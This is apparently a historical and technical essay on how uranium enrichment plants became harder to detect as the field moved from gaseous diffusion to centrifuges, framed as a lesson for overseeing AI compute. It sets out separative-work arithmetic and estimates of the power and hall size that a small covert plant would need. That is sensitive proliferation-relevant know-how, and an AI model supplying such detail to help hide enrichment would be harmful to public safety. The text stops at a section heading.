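# From gaseous diffusion to centrifuges: how uranium enrichment became harder to detect, and what that suggests for oversight of AI compute

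## Uranium enrichment and what makes a plant visible

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium above its natural level of about 0.7%. Power reactors use enriched uranium as fuel, and bombs use uranium enriched to much higher levels as their explosive material. For years after the Second World War, the only practical method was gaseous diffusion, which required plants so large and used so much electricity that outsiders could find the plants and estimate their output. Gas centrifuges later did the same work in much smaller plants, and laser methods may shrink them again. This history raises the question of what happens to oversight that relies on seeing large facilities when a technology gets smaller.

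AI governance researchers draw on this history because many proposals for overseeing AI rely on data centers being large and few. A steep fall in the size or power use of AI hardware would test those proposals much as the centrifuge tested nuclear inspection.

### Isotopes, gas and cascades

Isotopes are forms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. Every uranium atom has 92 protons, which fix its chemistry, but uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238, which makes up 99.3% of natural uranium, has 146. Only uranium-235 splits when a slow neutron hits it, and most power reactors depend on that reaction. Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, explains that the two are hard to separate because chemical reactions take place at the outer edge of an atom's electron cloud, where a few extra neutrons make almost no difference, so the usual chemical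 ways of purifying a substance fail. Nearly every enrichment method uses the small difference in mass instead.

Diffusion and centrifuge plants work on uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine that becomes a gas at moderate temperatures. A molecule containing uranium-235 weighs a little under 1% less than one containing uranium-238. A diffusion plant pumps the gas against a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules, which move slightly faster, pass through slightly more often. A centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder, which concentrates the heavier molecules near the wall. Each barrier or centrifuge splits its feed into a product slightly richer in uranium-235 and a depleted stream called tails.

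The standard measure of a single machine's performance is its separation factor, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product divided by the same ratio in the tails. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a factor of no more than 1.004 for gaseous diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges. Both methods enrich uranium only slightly in one pass, so operators link machines in a cascade. Machines running in parallel form a stage, which increases the flow. The stages are connected in series to increase the enrichment, with each passing its product forward and its tails back.

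The number of stages needed to enrich uranium depends heavily on the separation factor. Enriching natural uranium to 90% raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 from about 0.0072 to 9, roughly 1,250-fold. In an ideal cascade, which mixes only streams of the same composition, each stage multiplies that ratio by the square root of the separation factor. A factor of 1.5 therefore requires about 35 stages, in line with the 30 to 40 that Wood and colleagues give for a first-generation centrifuge, while a factor of 1.004 requires more than 3,500.

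### One technology, two lawful and unlawful uses

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA 2022) classifies uranium enriched to less than 20% as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched (HEU). Most power reactors run on LEU enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons and some submarine and research reactors use uranium enriched to about 90%. The 20% threshold has a physical basis, though not a sharp one. According to Krass, uranium metal enriched to less than 10% cannot explode, because the mass needed for a chain reaction becomes practically infinite. That mass drops quickly as enrichment rises above 10%.

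The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to reactor grade or to weapons grade. To enrich further, an operator can add stages or send the product of a cascade through again. Reactor fuel is also much closer to weapons material than the percentages suggest. In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 800 of the other atoms leaves 7 in 200, or 3.5%, which is a normal reactor grade. Removing another 192 leaves 7 in 8, close to 90%. (This count ignores the uranium-235 lost to the tails.) Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could produce HEU for dozens of weapons a year.

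International law had to accommodate this overlap. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In exchange, every party undertakes to negotiate toward disarmament, and the treaty affirms the non-nuclear states' right to peaceful nuclear technology. A state may therefore build an enrichment plant for fuel if it reports the plant.

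The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, runs a safeguards system of accounting, measurement and inspection. It describes the purpose of safeguards as verifying what states have promised and deterring violations through the risk of early detection. The agency does not claim to give absolute assurance, and its inspectors cannot stop a state that decides to break its promises. They can only raise the alarm early enough for other governments to act. Coverage is wide but uneven. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that safeguards apply only to particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only to selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, in the five nuclear-weapon states.

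### Separative work

To compare plants, or to say how large a plant a bomb requires, engineers need a measure of enrichment that does not depend on the machine. The change in percentage will not do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* gives the reason with a limiting case: a centrifuge filled with a single pure isotope separates nothing, although it runs exactly as it would on a mixture. The physicist Paul Dirac addressed the problem in 1941 by giving every batch of gas a "value", equal to its mass multiplied by a function of its composition:

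V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235. The function is zero for an even mixture and rises toward either pure isotope. Separative work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered it:

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and the subscripts mark the uranium-235 fraction of each. Since V is a pure number, the result is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one separative work unit (SWU). According to an MIT course note, the cost of an enrichment task is proportional to its separative work. The SWU doesn't measure energy, so two plants with the same SWU capacity can use very different amounts of electricity. A plant can therefore lose most of its visibility and remain just as useful to a weapons program.

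Suppose an operator wants 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235, starting from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaving tails at 0.3%. The feed must contain as much uranium-235 as the product and tails combined, so the operator needs (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed and is left with about 217 kg of tails.

| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
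| Product | 1.0 | 90% | 1.758 | 1.8 |
| Tails | 217.2 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 1,253.8 |
| Feed | 218.2 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 1,062.6 |

Adding the value of the product to the value of the tails and subtracting the value of the feed gives about 193 SWU. Almost all of the gain is in the tails, so most of the work in enriching a small amount of uranium is removing uranium-235 from a large amount.

For planning, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. For HEU that is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%, which takes about 5,360 SWU to produce. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) gives the same figure and a rule of thumb of roughly 5,000 SWU per significant quantity. An operator short of uranium could reduce the feed to 176 kg per kilogram of product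 by leaving only 0.2% uranium-235 in the tails, but the work would rise to about 227 SWU per kilogram, or 6,300 SWU per significant quantity.

The 25 kg figure helps determine how often inspectors visit, but it is neither the minimum for a weapon nor a critical mass, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Lowering it would mean more inspections and a larger budget, so revising it is a political matter among member states. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions, uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg.

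5,000 SWU is very little by industrial standards. The French diffusion plant at Tricastin had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, about two thousand times as much. Krass rated the centrifuges of the early 1980s at 5 to 100 SWU a year each, so producing a significant quantity in a year took about a thousand of the weakest machines or about fifty of the strongest. A plant that can produce enough material for a weapon can therefore be far smaller than a commercial fuel plant, and whether anyone can detect it depends heavily on the type of machine it uses.

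### The kinds of signature

A signature is anything about a facility that an outsider can observe. Enrichment plants have several.

- Electric power reaches a plant through lines and substations that show up in photographs. A diffusion plant drives its gas with hundreds or thousands of large compressors; a centrifuge plant, by Boyer's estimate, uses about a fiftieth of the electricity.
- Heat is where nearly all that power ends up. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, used declassified pictures from the American Corona spy satellites to show that commercial satellites with one-meter resolution would be able to detect vapor plumes at large cooling towers. A plume reveals that a plant is running as well as that it exists.
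- Floor area and layout can give a plant away even when it uses little power. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021), on North Korea's main nuclear site, notes that a production-scale plant needs a large hall, usually with support buildings beside it, because crews assemble and maintain centrifuges on site. Yet existing buildings can take over much of this with minor changes, as a former fuel factory at Yongbyon could.
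- Emissions are traces of enriched or depleted uranium in dust, soil or water. They are strong evidence because nature does not produce those isotope ratios in quantity. Centrifuge plants emit very little, since most of their pipes run below atmospheric pressure and a leak tends to draw air in.
- Feed material has to come from somewhere: a mine or an import, then a conversion plant that turns uranium into hexafluoride.
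- Purchases can point to a program before any building exists. GlobalSecurity.org's *Uranium Signatures* mentions maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in some centrifuges, along with high-voltage power supplies and large vacuum systems for an older electromagnetic method.
- People carry designs and skills across borders. Iraq's secret centrifuge program floundered until several German engineers helped it, and such specialists are few enough for intelligence services to watch.

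A better separating machine can reduce a plant's power use, heat and floor area, but it doesn't remove the need for feed, which depends on the balance of uranium-235 in the worked example. With tails of 0.3%, a significant quantity takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium whether the plant uses diffusion, centrifuges or lasers. Feed is therefore the most durable physical signature, though not necessarily an easy one to follow. Six tonnes of uranium makes about 9 tonnes of hexafluoride, which fits in one standard feed cylinder, and a state that diverts LEU from a declared plant needs less feed. Purchases and people attract attention while a country depends on foreign parts and expertise, but less once its own factories and engineers can do the job.

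### Finding, measuring and noticing in time

In a state with full safeguards, IAEA inspectors look for diversion of declared material, for undeclared production at declared plants, and for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Dividing this work by what the observer already knows is more useful for a history of how visible enrichment plants have been.

Finding an unreported enrichment plant means searching a whole country. Searchers need either a signature detectable from far away, such as heat or a large building, or a lead from procurement records or an informant that narrows the area. Swabs and soil samples help once there are specific sites to sample.

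Once a site is known, the narrower problem is to measure how much separative work the plant can do and how much it has done. An analyst outside the plant has to infer this from floor area, power or cooling. Inspectors with access can weigh cylinders, measure enrichment and compare the results with the operator's books, so they rely much less on the plant's outward signs.

The remaining task is to notice in time if a declared plant starts making HEU, which can happen even when everyone knows the plant's location and size. The IAEA estimates that turning pure HEU compounds into metal bomb components takes one to three weeks, while starting from LEU takes three to twelve months because the material needs further enrichment. The detection goals Boyer lists reflect this difference, at one month for unirradiated HEU and one year for LEU.

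Smaller technology makes a plant harder to find because there is less to see. It also makes timely notice harder, because a plant that holds less gas can change enrichment levels faster. A cascade must fill and settle before it yields product at a new enrichment, and Krass puts that delay at weeks or months for plants with large inventories and small separation factors. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, and Wood and colleagues estimate that a cascade built for LEU could begin turning its own product into HEU within days. But a smaller inventory can make measurement easier if inspectors have access, because a small percentage error in measuring a very large stock inside the machines can hide a bomb's worth of uranium.

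## 1943–1960: gaseous diffusion plants and how outsiders measured them

### How diffusion separates isotopes

The speeds of the molecules limit diffusion's separation factor to about 1.004. At a given temperature, the molecules of any gas have the same average kinetic energy, so their speed is inversely proportional to the square root of their mass. A molecule of uranium hexafluoride has a mass of 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238, so the lighter molecules are faster by a factor of the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043. Real barriers separate the gas less well than this because some of it slips through the larger pores without separating, and because the gas that stays behind becomes poorer in uranium-235 as the lighter molecules leave.

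*Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants* (Philippe and Glaser, 2014) describes the equipment at Pierrelatte, the French military plant that began producing HEU in 1967. Each stage had a compressor, a heat exchanger and two linked diffusers, which held thousands of thin porous tubes. The compressor drove gas into the tubes, and about half of it passed through the walls to the low-pressure side and continued up the cascade. This gas lost most of its pressure in the process, so the next compressor had to restore it, at a compression ratio of 8 to 1 in the lower part of the plant. Compression heated the gas, so every stage needed cooling. But the gas could solidify in the equipment below about 40 °C, so the operators kept the air in the building at 55 °C.

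A low separation factor increases the number of stages and, even more steeply, the amount of gas that the compressors must move. Philippe and Glaser calculate the separative work of each section of the plant as

U = ½ L S (α − 1)²

Here U is the separative work per year, L the kilograms of uranium that flow through each stage in a year, S the number of stages and α the separation factor of a stage. At Pierrelatte α averaged about 1.00193. This figure appears to compare a stage's product with its feed, while the limit of 1.004 compares product with tails, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. With an α of 1.00193, the compressors must move about 540 tonnes of uranium to produce one SWU, counting the same uranium again each time it passes through. A 150-kilowatt compressor in the lower part of the plant moved about 107,000 tonnes of uranium a year, so one SWU took roughly 6,600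 kilowatt-hours.

At that rate, producing a significant quantity of HEU in a year would take only about 4 megawatts of continuous power, a modest load for a factory. But the number of stages depends on the enrichment an operator wants and almost not at all on the amount. Pierrelatte's first design, from 1956, had 2,500 stages. (An ideal cascade would have had more; circulating extra gas reduces the number of stages but uses more power.) The last section of the finished plant carried one-sixtieth of the flow of the first and still needed 1,150 compressors. A government that wanted even a little HEU from diffusion therefore had to build thousands of stages, which gave it good reason to make them large.

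### The American plants

The United States built its first diffusion plant, K-25, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2007) puts its end-of-war capacity at about 100,000 SWU a year, enough in principle for some 19 significant quantities. Over the next decade, the government added buildings at Oak Ridge and opened two more plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio. The peak capacities below date from the 1980s, after many upgrades. The HEU totals are from Philippe and Glaser and cover military production.

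| Plant | First output | Peak capacity (million SWU a year) | HEU produced (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1945 | 8.5 | 491 |
| Paducah | 1952 | 11.3 | none |
| Portsmouth | 1956 | 7.4 | 552 |

Oak Ridge drew about 2,000 megawatts, according to *Mission to Birch Woods*, CIA analyst Lowenhaupt's account of early spy flights over Siberia. Two large modern reactors generate about that much. The French commercial plant at Tricastin later used almost all the output of a four-reactor power station when running at full capacity. A load this size needs its own power stations and transmission lines, which a foreign analyst could look for even without seeing the enrichment plant itself.

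### Finding the Soviet plants

In July 1948, a year before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* told the president that it was "impossible to determine" how far the project had advanced. The agency based its projections on American, British and Canadian experience. In 1954, analysts still had "only meager evidence" on isotope separation, according to an estimate quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, and they called the lack of a figure for enrichment capacity one of their most serious gaps.

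The Soviet government hid its main nuclear plants in closed cities that appeared on no map, deep in the forests of the Urals and Siberia, and banned flights over them. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, argued for moving the site of the first plutonium complex to a lakeshore, because lake water would cool the plant without towers, which gave off steam that could reveal its location. He dismissed the objection that pilots could use the lake as a landmark, because the area had many lakes of similar shape.

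Analysts had to do a lot of searching before they could measure the plant near Tomsk, in Siberia. In the summer of 1957, Lowenhaupt had to choose targets for the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. The plane's best photographs covered a strip only five miles wide, and at Tomsk it would have no fuel to spare for a search, so he needed a location in advance. Reports from former prisoners and deportees were thin, and one informant seemed mentally ill. The most useful report came from a German tailor, who in 1949 had seen about 12,000 prisoners go to work in a fenced area north of the city. His supervisor had told him the site would be an atomic plant.

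The evidence on what the plant did came from a fur hat that a CIA officer obtained in 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on its surface, very slightly enriched in uranium-235. They found no uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so the uranium had come neither from fallout nor from reactor fuel. These findings and the size of the site pointed to an enrichment plant. On August 21, 1957, a U-2 photographed the spot the tailor had described and found a complex of about 40 square miles, with four diffusion buildings in operation and a fifth under construction.

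Lowenhaupt had expected such photographs to settle most questions about output, but interpreting them took months because Soviet engineers had designed their plants from scratch and the layouts were unfamiliar. He judged the diffusion plant to be about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge. The photographs could not show how long each building had been running, which matters as much as capacity when estimating the stockpile. Analysts got most of those dates the following spring from a defector who had served in a construction brigade there. The interpreters also made at least one error. They reported that one of the site's reactors was nearing completion and mentioned none in operation, when one was already running.

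### The photograph of the Urals control room

The most detailed case of outside measurement concerns Verkh Neyvinsk, a diffusion plant in the Urals that US intelligence had already located. Lowenhaupt describes it in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), published in the CIA's classified journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once directed power flows around Boston, noticed a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the control room of the Urals electricity grid in Sverdlovsk, with a wall-sized diagram of power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture.

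Reeves did not know which region the board covered, which way was north or what the symbols meant. He found his starting point in the lower left corner, where the pattern of lines leaving one long panel matched a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had also reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met another line from the southeast. He could name several more panels by following these lines across the board.

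He then tested his reading of the symbols. If certain dots stood for generators, one of the stations he had identified had eight generators and another had five. A British delegation had visited both stations in 1957 and reported the same numbers. Reeves concluded that the board covered the whole Urals region, with south to the right, and showed only the 110- and 220-kilovolt lines.

Filling in the rest took three months, and working out the implications took two more. Reeves later counted 103 references in Soviet newspapers and technical journals and about 25 local photographs, along with reports from delegations and returned prisoners of war. Photographs from unmanned balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union showed where strips of forest had been cleared for power lines. The atomic sites stood out on the board as large substations that no city needed. A copy of the same *Ogonyok*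 picture that included slightly more at the top showed another substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

The picture omitted one important power line. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals described it as running 102 miles from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura, in the north, "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves found that 102 miles along the railroad from the station reached only as far as Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of the city. A balloon photograph then showed that the line bypassed the one large industrial town on the way, so he inferred that the station existed to supply the diffusion plant and an unidentified atomic complex near the station.

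By April 1959 Reeves had identified ten power lines supplying the Verkh Neyvinsk complex, seven at 110 kilovolts and three at 220. From the lines and the generating stations behind them, he estimated that the plant received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%, half of Oak Ridge's supply. That July a U-2 photographed the site. The substations looked much as he had deduced, and a detailed study of the pictures indicated that his estimate was about 10% too high. The CIA had no Soviet meter readings, so it could only check his estimate against a better outside estimate, but the two relied on largely different evidence.

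Reeves's success also depended on an unusual amount of published material. Soviet censors treated the Urals grid as secret, but engineers wrote about new lines and generators in their journals, and the authorities celebrated them in print. His confidence also varied by site. He estimated that the plutonium complex at Kyshtym used 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30%.

Aerial and satellite photography later extended coverage to the whole country. According to Bukharin, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center producing HEU or plutonium by 1965. Some identifications came late. Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes a US estimate from about 1961 that listed two diffusion plants and only a "probable" third near Lake Baikal. That plant, at Angarsk, had been operating since 1957 by Philippe and Glaser's dates.

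### From megawatts to kilograms

The separative work a diffusion plant can do is limited by its power supply and the best efficiency the technology can reach. A power estimate therefore gave analysts an upper bound on output, but only if they knew how good Soviet barriers and compressors were and could be sure that the plant used only diffusion. If the plant was less efficient, or idle for part of the year, its output would fall well below the bound.

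With equipment like Pierrelatte's, 1,000 megawatts would yield about 1.3 million SWU a year, enough for some 250 significant quantities. Because separative work rises with the square of α − 1, a barrier that increased that term by 20% would add 44% to the output from the same flow of gas. Pairing the diffusers in each stage, as the French did, can raise a stage's separative power by 89%. Neither improvement would have been visible in a photograph of the roof. Bukharin reports that in 1965 US analysts considered their estimates of the power going into Soviet diffusion plants reasonably accurate but their estimates of production capacity very uncertain. Estimating a data center's computing capacity from its power supply involves a similar conversion.

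Analysts still had to give policymakers a number. The estimate from about 1961 put the Soviet total at the equivalent of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium-235 by the middle of that year and projected 285,000 kg by mid-1966. These figures were more precise than the evidence on plant efficiency justified. Uncertainty remains even with full access to published design data. Philippe and Glaser calculate that the Pierrelatte plant produced 14 ± 2 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium over its lifetime, while earlier estimates put the total at 35 ± 5 tonnes.

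The assumption that the Verkh Neyvinsk plant used only diffusion was wrong, because a pilot centrifuge plant had started up there in 1957. Later centrifuges needed about one-fiftieth as much power as diffusion for the same enrichment, so 20 megawatts of centrifuges could match 1,000 megawatts of diffusion. That 20 megawatts would have fallen well within the 150-megawatt margin of error in Reeves's estimate.

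### Lanzhou

US analysts made a worse mistake about China's first diffusion plant, at Lanzhou. The Soviet Union helped build it, and the building was complete and largely equipped when Soviet experts left in August 1960 (Swegle, 2021). US intelligence had photographed it by then, but in April 1962 analysts still only suspected that it was a diffusion plant (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62*, 1962).

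A year later, intelligence analysts had better pictures of Lanzhou and drew a firmer conclusion. The Office of the Historian's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), an intelligence estimate from that July, bases its assessment on floor area and power supply, which analysts had also used in the Urals. They argued that the main building was large enough to make reactor-grade uranium, but that weapon-grade material would need at least twice the floor area. Only two of a probable 38 transformers stood beside the building, and the hydroelectric plant apparently meant to supply it was far from finished. The analysts judged that Lanzhou could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and more likely would not until 1968 or 1969. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor they had found at Baotou.

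China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, and the US Air Force collected debris showing that the bomb had used HEU. According to Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, the State Department's intelligence bureau still did not believe two weeks later that Lanzhou had been running long enough to have made the uranium. It could not identify another source in China and found it hard to imagine that the Soviet Union had supplied the material. The uranium did come from Lanzhou, which by Burr's account had begun producing weapon-grade uranium by late 1963, a few months after analysts had concluded that it could not do so before 1966.

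The estimate was wrong partly because its photographs showed a construction site at a single moment, and partly because analysts assumed that a plant needed enough stages to reach weapon grade in one continuous run. According to an assessment written after the test, apparently by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and published by the National Security Archive, the single building probably held too few stages for a continuous run, but the operators could have worked in batches, sending partly enriched uranium through the same equipment again.

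Analysts remained unsure of Lanzhou's capacity after the puzzle over the bomb was solved. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* reports that they initially mismeasured Lanzhou's main hall, and that the error affected estimates of China's enrichment capacity for decades. Lanzhou closed in 1997, and ten years later Laughter's survey still listed its capacity as 900,000 SWU a year in one place and 500,000 in another.

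## 1954–1970: the centrifuge and the expected loss of detection

The pilot plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used a method that American officials knew about and had set aside. Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first succeeded in 1934, when he separated chlorine isotopes using a rotor in a vacuum, which kept outside heat from stirring up the gas. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, tried centrifuges on uranium but gave up because the machines kept breaking down.

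In November 1954, a committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program, recommended an orderly effort to develop the centrifuge. The AEC never acted on the advice, and until 1960 the American effort was a modest experiment at the University of Virginia. According to an AEC paper in the collection of the National Security Archive (2022), the United States had no foreseeable need for a centrifuge plant, the method looked uneconomic compared with diffusion, and budgets were tight. These reasons made sense for the United States because it already owned three large diffusion plants. They were much weaker for a country that had none and wanted only a few bombs.

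### Zippe and the Soviet design

After the war, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on isotope separation at laboratories on the Black Sea. Soviet security officials knew that most of them would eventually go home and talk about their work. According to Bukharin's history of atomic intelligence, they therefore kept the scientists away from weapons production and made them wait two years before leaving. The returning scientists still gave Western intelligence much of its early information.

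One of them, a machinist identified in CIA records only as Kaiblinger, described the centrifuge work in a report dated June 1955. He supplied a diagram of a machine and named several colleagues, including the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe. But he had seen little progress in the late 1940s and passed on a colleague's opinion that no one could expect to use centrifuges on an industrial scale.

By then his information was out of date. In early 1952 the Soviet program had developed a short rotor that spun on a thin needle, with a magnetic bearing at the top. A short rotor can reach full speed without passing through the frequencies at which a longer one bends and vibrates, which makes it easier to build and more reliable. Wood and colleagues credit Zippe with the bearings, while Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, credits the design to "Russian experts".

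The Soviet Union released Zippe in the summer of 1956, and American intelligence officers soon found him. He briefed the AEC in Washington in early 1957, and between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the Soviet machine in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia. American officials learned a great deal from him about how the centrifuge worked, but probably very little about what the Soviet Union was doing with it, because he had left before the pilot plant started up and Soviet rules had kept foreigners out of production.

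### What a centrifuge plant gives off

The separation between the wall of the spinning cylinder and its center is

α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v²/2RT]

Here M₂ − M₁ is the difference in molecular weight, which is 3 for uranium hexafluoride, v is the speed of the wall, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. The centrifuge's separation factor depends on the difference between the two masses, while diffusion's depends on their ratio, which is very close to one. The centrifuge's factor also rises steeply with speed. Near room temperature, a wall speed of 300 meters per second, which the best West German machine could reach in 1960, gives a factor of about 1.06. At 450 meters per second the factor is about 1.13. Slow circulation of gas along the rotor multiplies the effect, so a complete machine reaches a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

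A centrifuge holds little gas because it has to run at low pressure. If the gas near the wall became too dense, it would turn solid, and the rotor would lose its balance and crash. Gas passes through the machine at only milligrams per second, so a centrifuge plant doesn't need the large compressors used in gaseous diffusion.

Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, similar to an average food-service building, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. They conclude that infrared imaging cannot detect a centrifuge plant, and that its emissions are too faint to help find it unless searchers already know roughly where it is.

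To find the power needed for one bomb a year, an analyst also needs the electricity used per SWU. The lower part of the Pierrelatte diffusion plant used roughly 6,600 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Tricastin, built later and for commercial fuel, used no more than 2,900, since it produced 10.8 million SWU a year with almost the whole output of four reactors of about 900 megawatts each. Boyer estimated that centrifuges use a fiftieth as much electricity, which gives 58 to 132 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Multiplying each rate by 5,000 SWU and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power.

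| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor | up to 1.004 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Stages to reach about 90% in an ideal cascade | more than 3,500 | 30 to 40 |
| Electricity per SWU (kWh) | 2,900 to 6,600 | 58 to 132 |
| Average power for 5,000 SWU a year | 1.7 to 3.8 MW | 33 to 75 kW |
| Power per square meter | 10,000 W | 160 W |

The saving was probably smaller for early machines. Bukharin reports that the Soviet conversion cut electricity use by a factor of about ten while capacity grew two- or threefold, which implies that electricity use per SWU fell by a factor of 20 to 30. Even with a twentyfold saving, a plant making one significant quantity a year would need less than 200 kilowatts.

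### Efficiency or minimum size

The figure for diffusion is also small, so efficiency per SWU cannot fully explain why diffusion plants were visible. Their thousands of stages mattered too. At 10,000 watts per square meter, a 3.8-megawatt plant would occupy 380 square meters. If it had the 2,500 stages of Pierrelatte's first design, each stage would have 0.15 square meters of floor for its compressor, heat exchanger and diffusers. Equipment of the kind Pierrelatte used could not have fit in that space.

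A more realistic small plant would give every stage the flow of Pierrelatte's last section, one-sixtieth of the flow in the first. 2,500 such stages could do at most about 8,300 SWU a year, according to the formula for separative work in a diffusion plant. They would use about 6 megawatts if compressor power fell in proportion to flow, and somewhat more in practice, since small compressors tend to be less efficient. Power use would still not have revealed the plant, but the builders would have needed a large hall and thousands of compressors, coolers and diffusers to produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

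A centrifuge cascade has no comparable minimum. About 35 machines in series can reach weapons grade, and adding more in parallel only increases the output. At 160 watts per square meter, the 33 to 75 kilowatts in the table correspond to a hall of about 200 to 470 square meters, or roughly half a basketball court to a full one.

The centrifuge's efficiency made the biggest difference to a superpower's plants, where it could cut power demand from 1,000 megawatts to a few tens. The centrifuge also made small plants worth building, which mattered more than efficiency to a country that wanted only a few weapons.

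### What American officials foresaw

AEC officials recognized the problem before any country outside the Soviet bloc had a working centrifuge plant. On December 7, 1959, the commission's director of classification, C. L. Marshall, warned a colleague that new centrifuge designs would let an "unfriendly nation" separate isotopes with little energy. In *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* (Marshall 1959), he argued for keeping the designs secret. He was thinking of China, which he wrongly expected to lack diffusion technology for many years.

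In February 1960, AEC officials briefed the CIA, the White House, and the State and Defense Departments. The commission's research director, Paul McDaniel, said that a fairly cheap centrifuge plant could make 500 kilograms of HEU a year, enough for about ten weapons, and that about 20 countries could build one. Another official estimated that 20 to 30 countries had the necessary skills.

The most detailed assessment came that month from analysts at Union Carbide, an AEC contractor. It is among the declassified studies in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The analysts concluded that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. The machines were less than a foot across and stood upright, so they could fit in a modest building that would be hard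 to find, especially in an industrial country.

The analysts estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need 4 megawatts, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a diffusion plant. The centrifuge plant's efficiency would depend heavily on its output. If it produced only 5,000 SWU a year, it would use about 7,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, no better than Pierrelatte. If it was as large as the one McDaniel described, it would use about 360, close to a twentieth of Pierrelatte's rate. In either case, much of the gap in power came from the centrifuge's ability to work on a small scale, since the diffusion plants were built on an industrial scale.

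They also estimated how long countries at different stages of development would need, and a second Union Carbide study revised the figures in 1964.

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
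| Little industry | Egypt | 8 years, with help | not possible | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

According to the 1960 study, the least industrialized countries would struggle to keep a plant completely secret because they would need help from abroad. But the 1964 summary stated that hiding the plants "should present no problem". It placed Pakistan in the group with little industry. Pakistan later built its plant with stolen European designs and imported equipment, a route close to the one the study had described for such countries.

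Between the two studies, Union Carbide built a test cascade. The AEC wanted to know how well centrifuges would work when connected, partly to judge how easily other countries could do the same. According to research by R. Scott Kemp, a co-author of Wood's article, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component and had a cascade running within 15 months. It operated at 80% efficiency. The team had better access to knowledge and industry than most countries would have, and a test cascade is much smaller than a weapons plant. Still, the team's speed is hard to reconcile with the 1964 study's longer estimates.

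### The secrecy agreement of 1960

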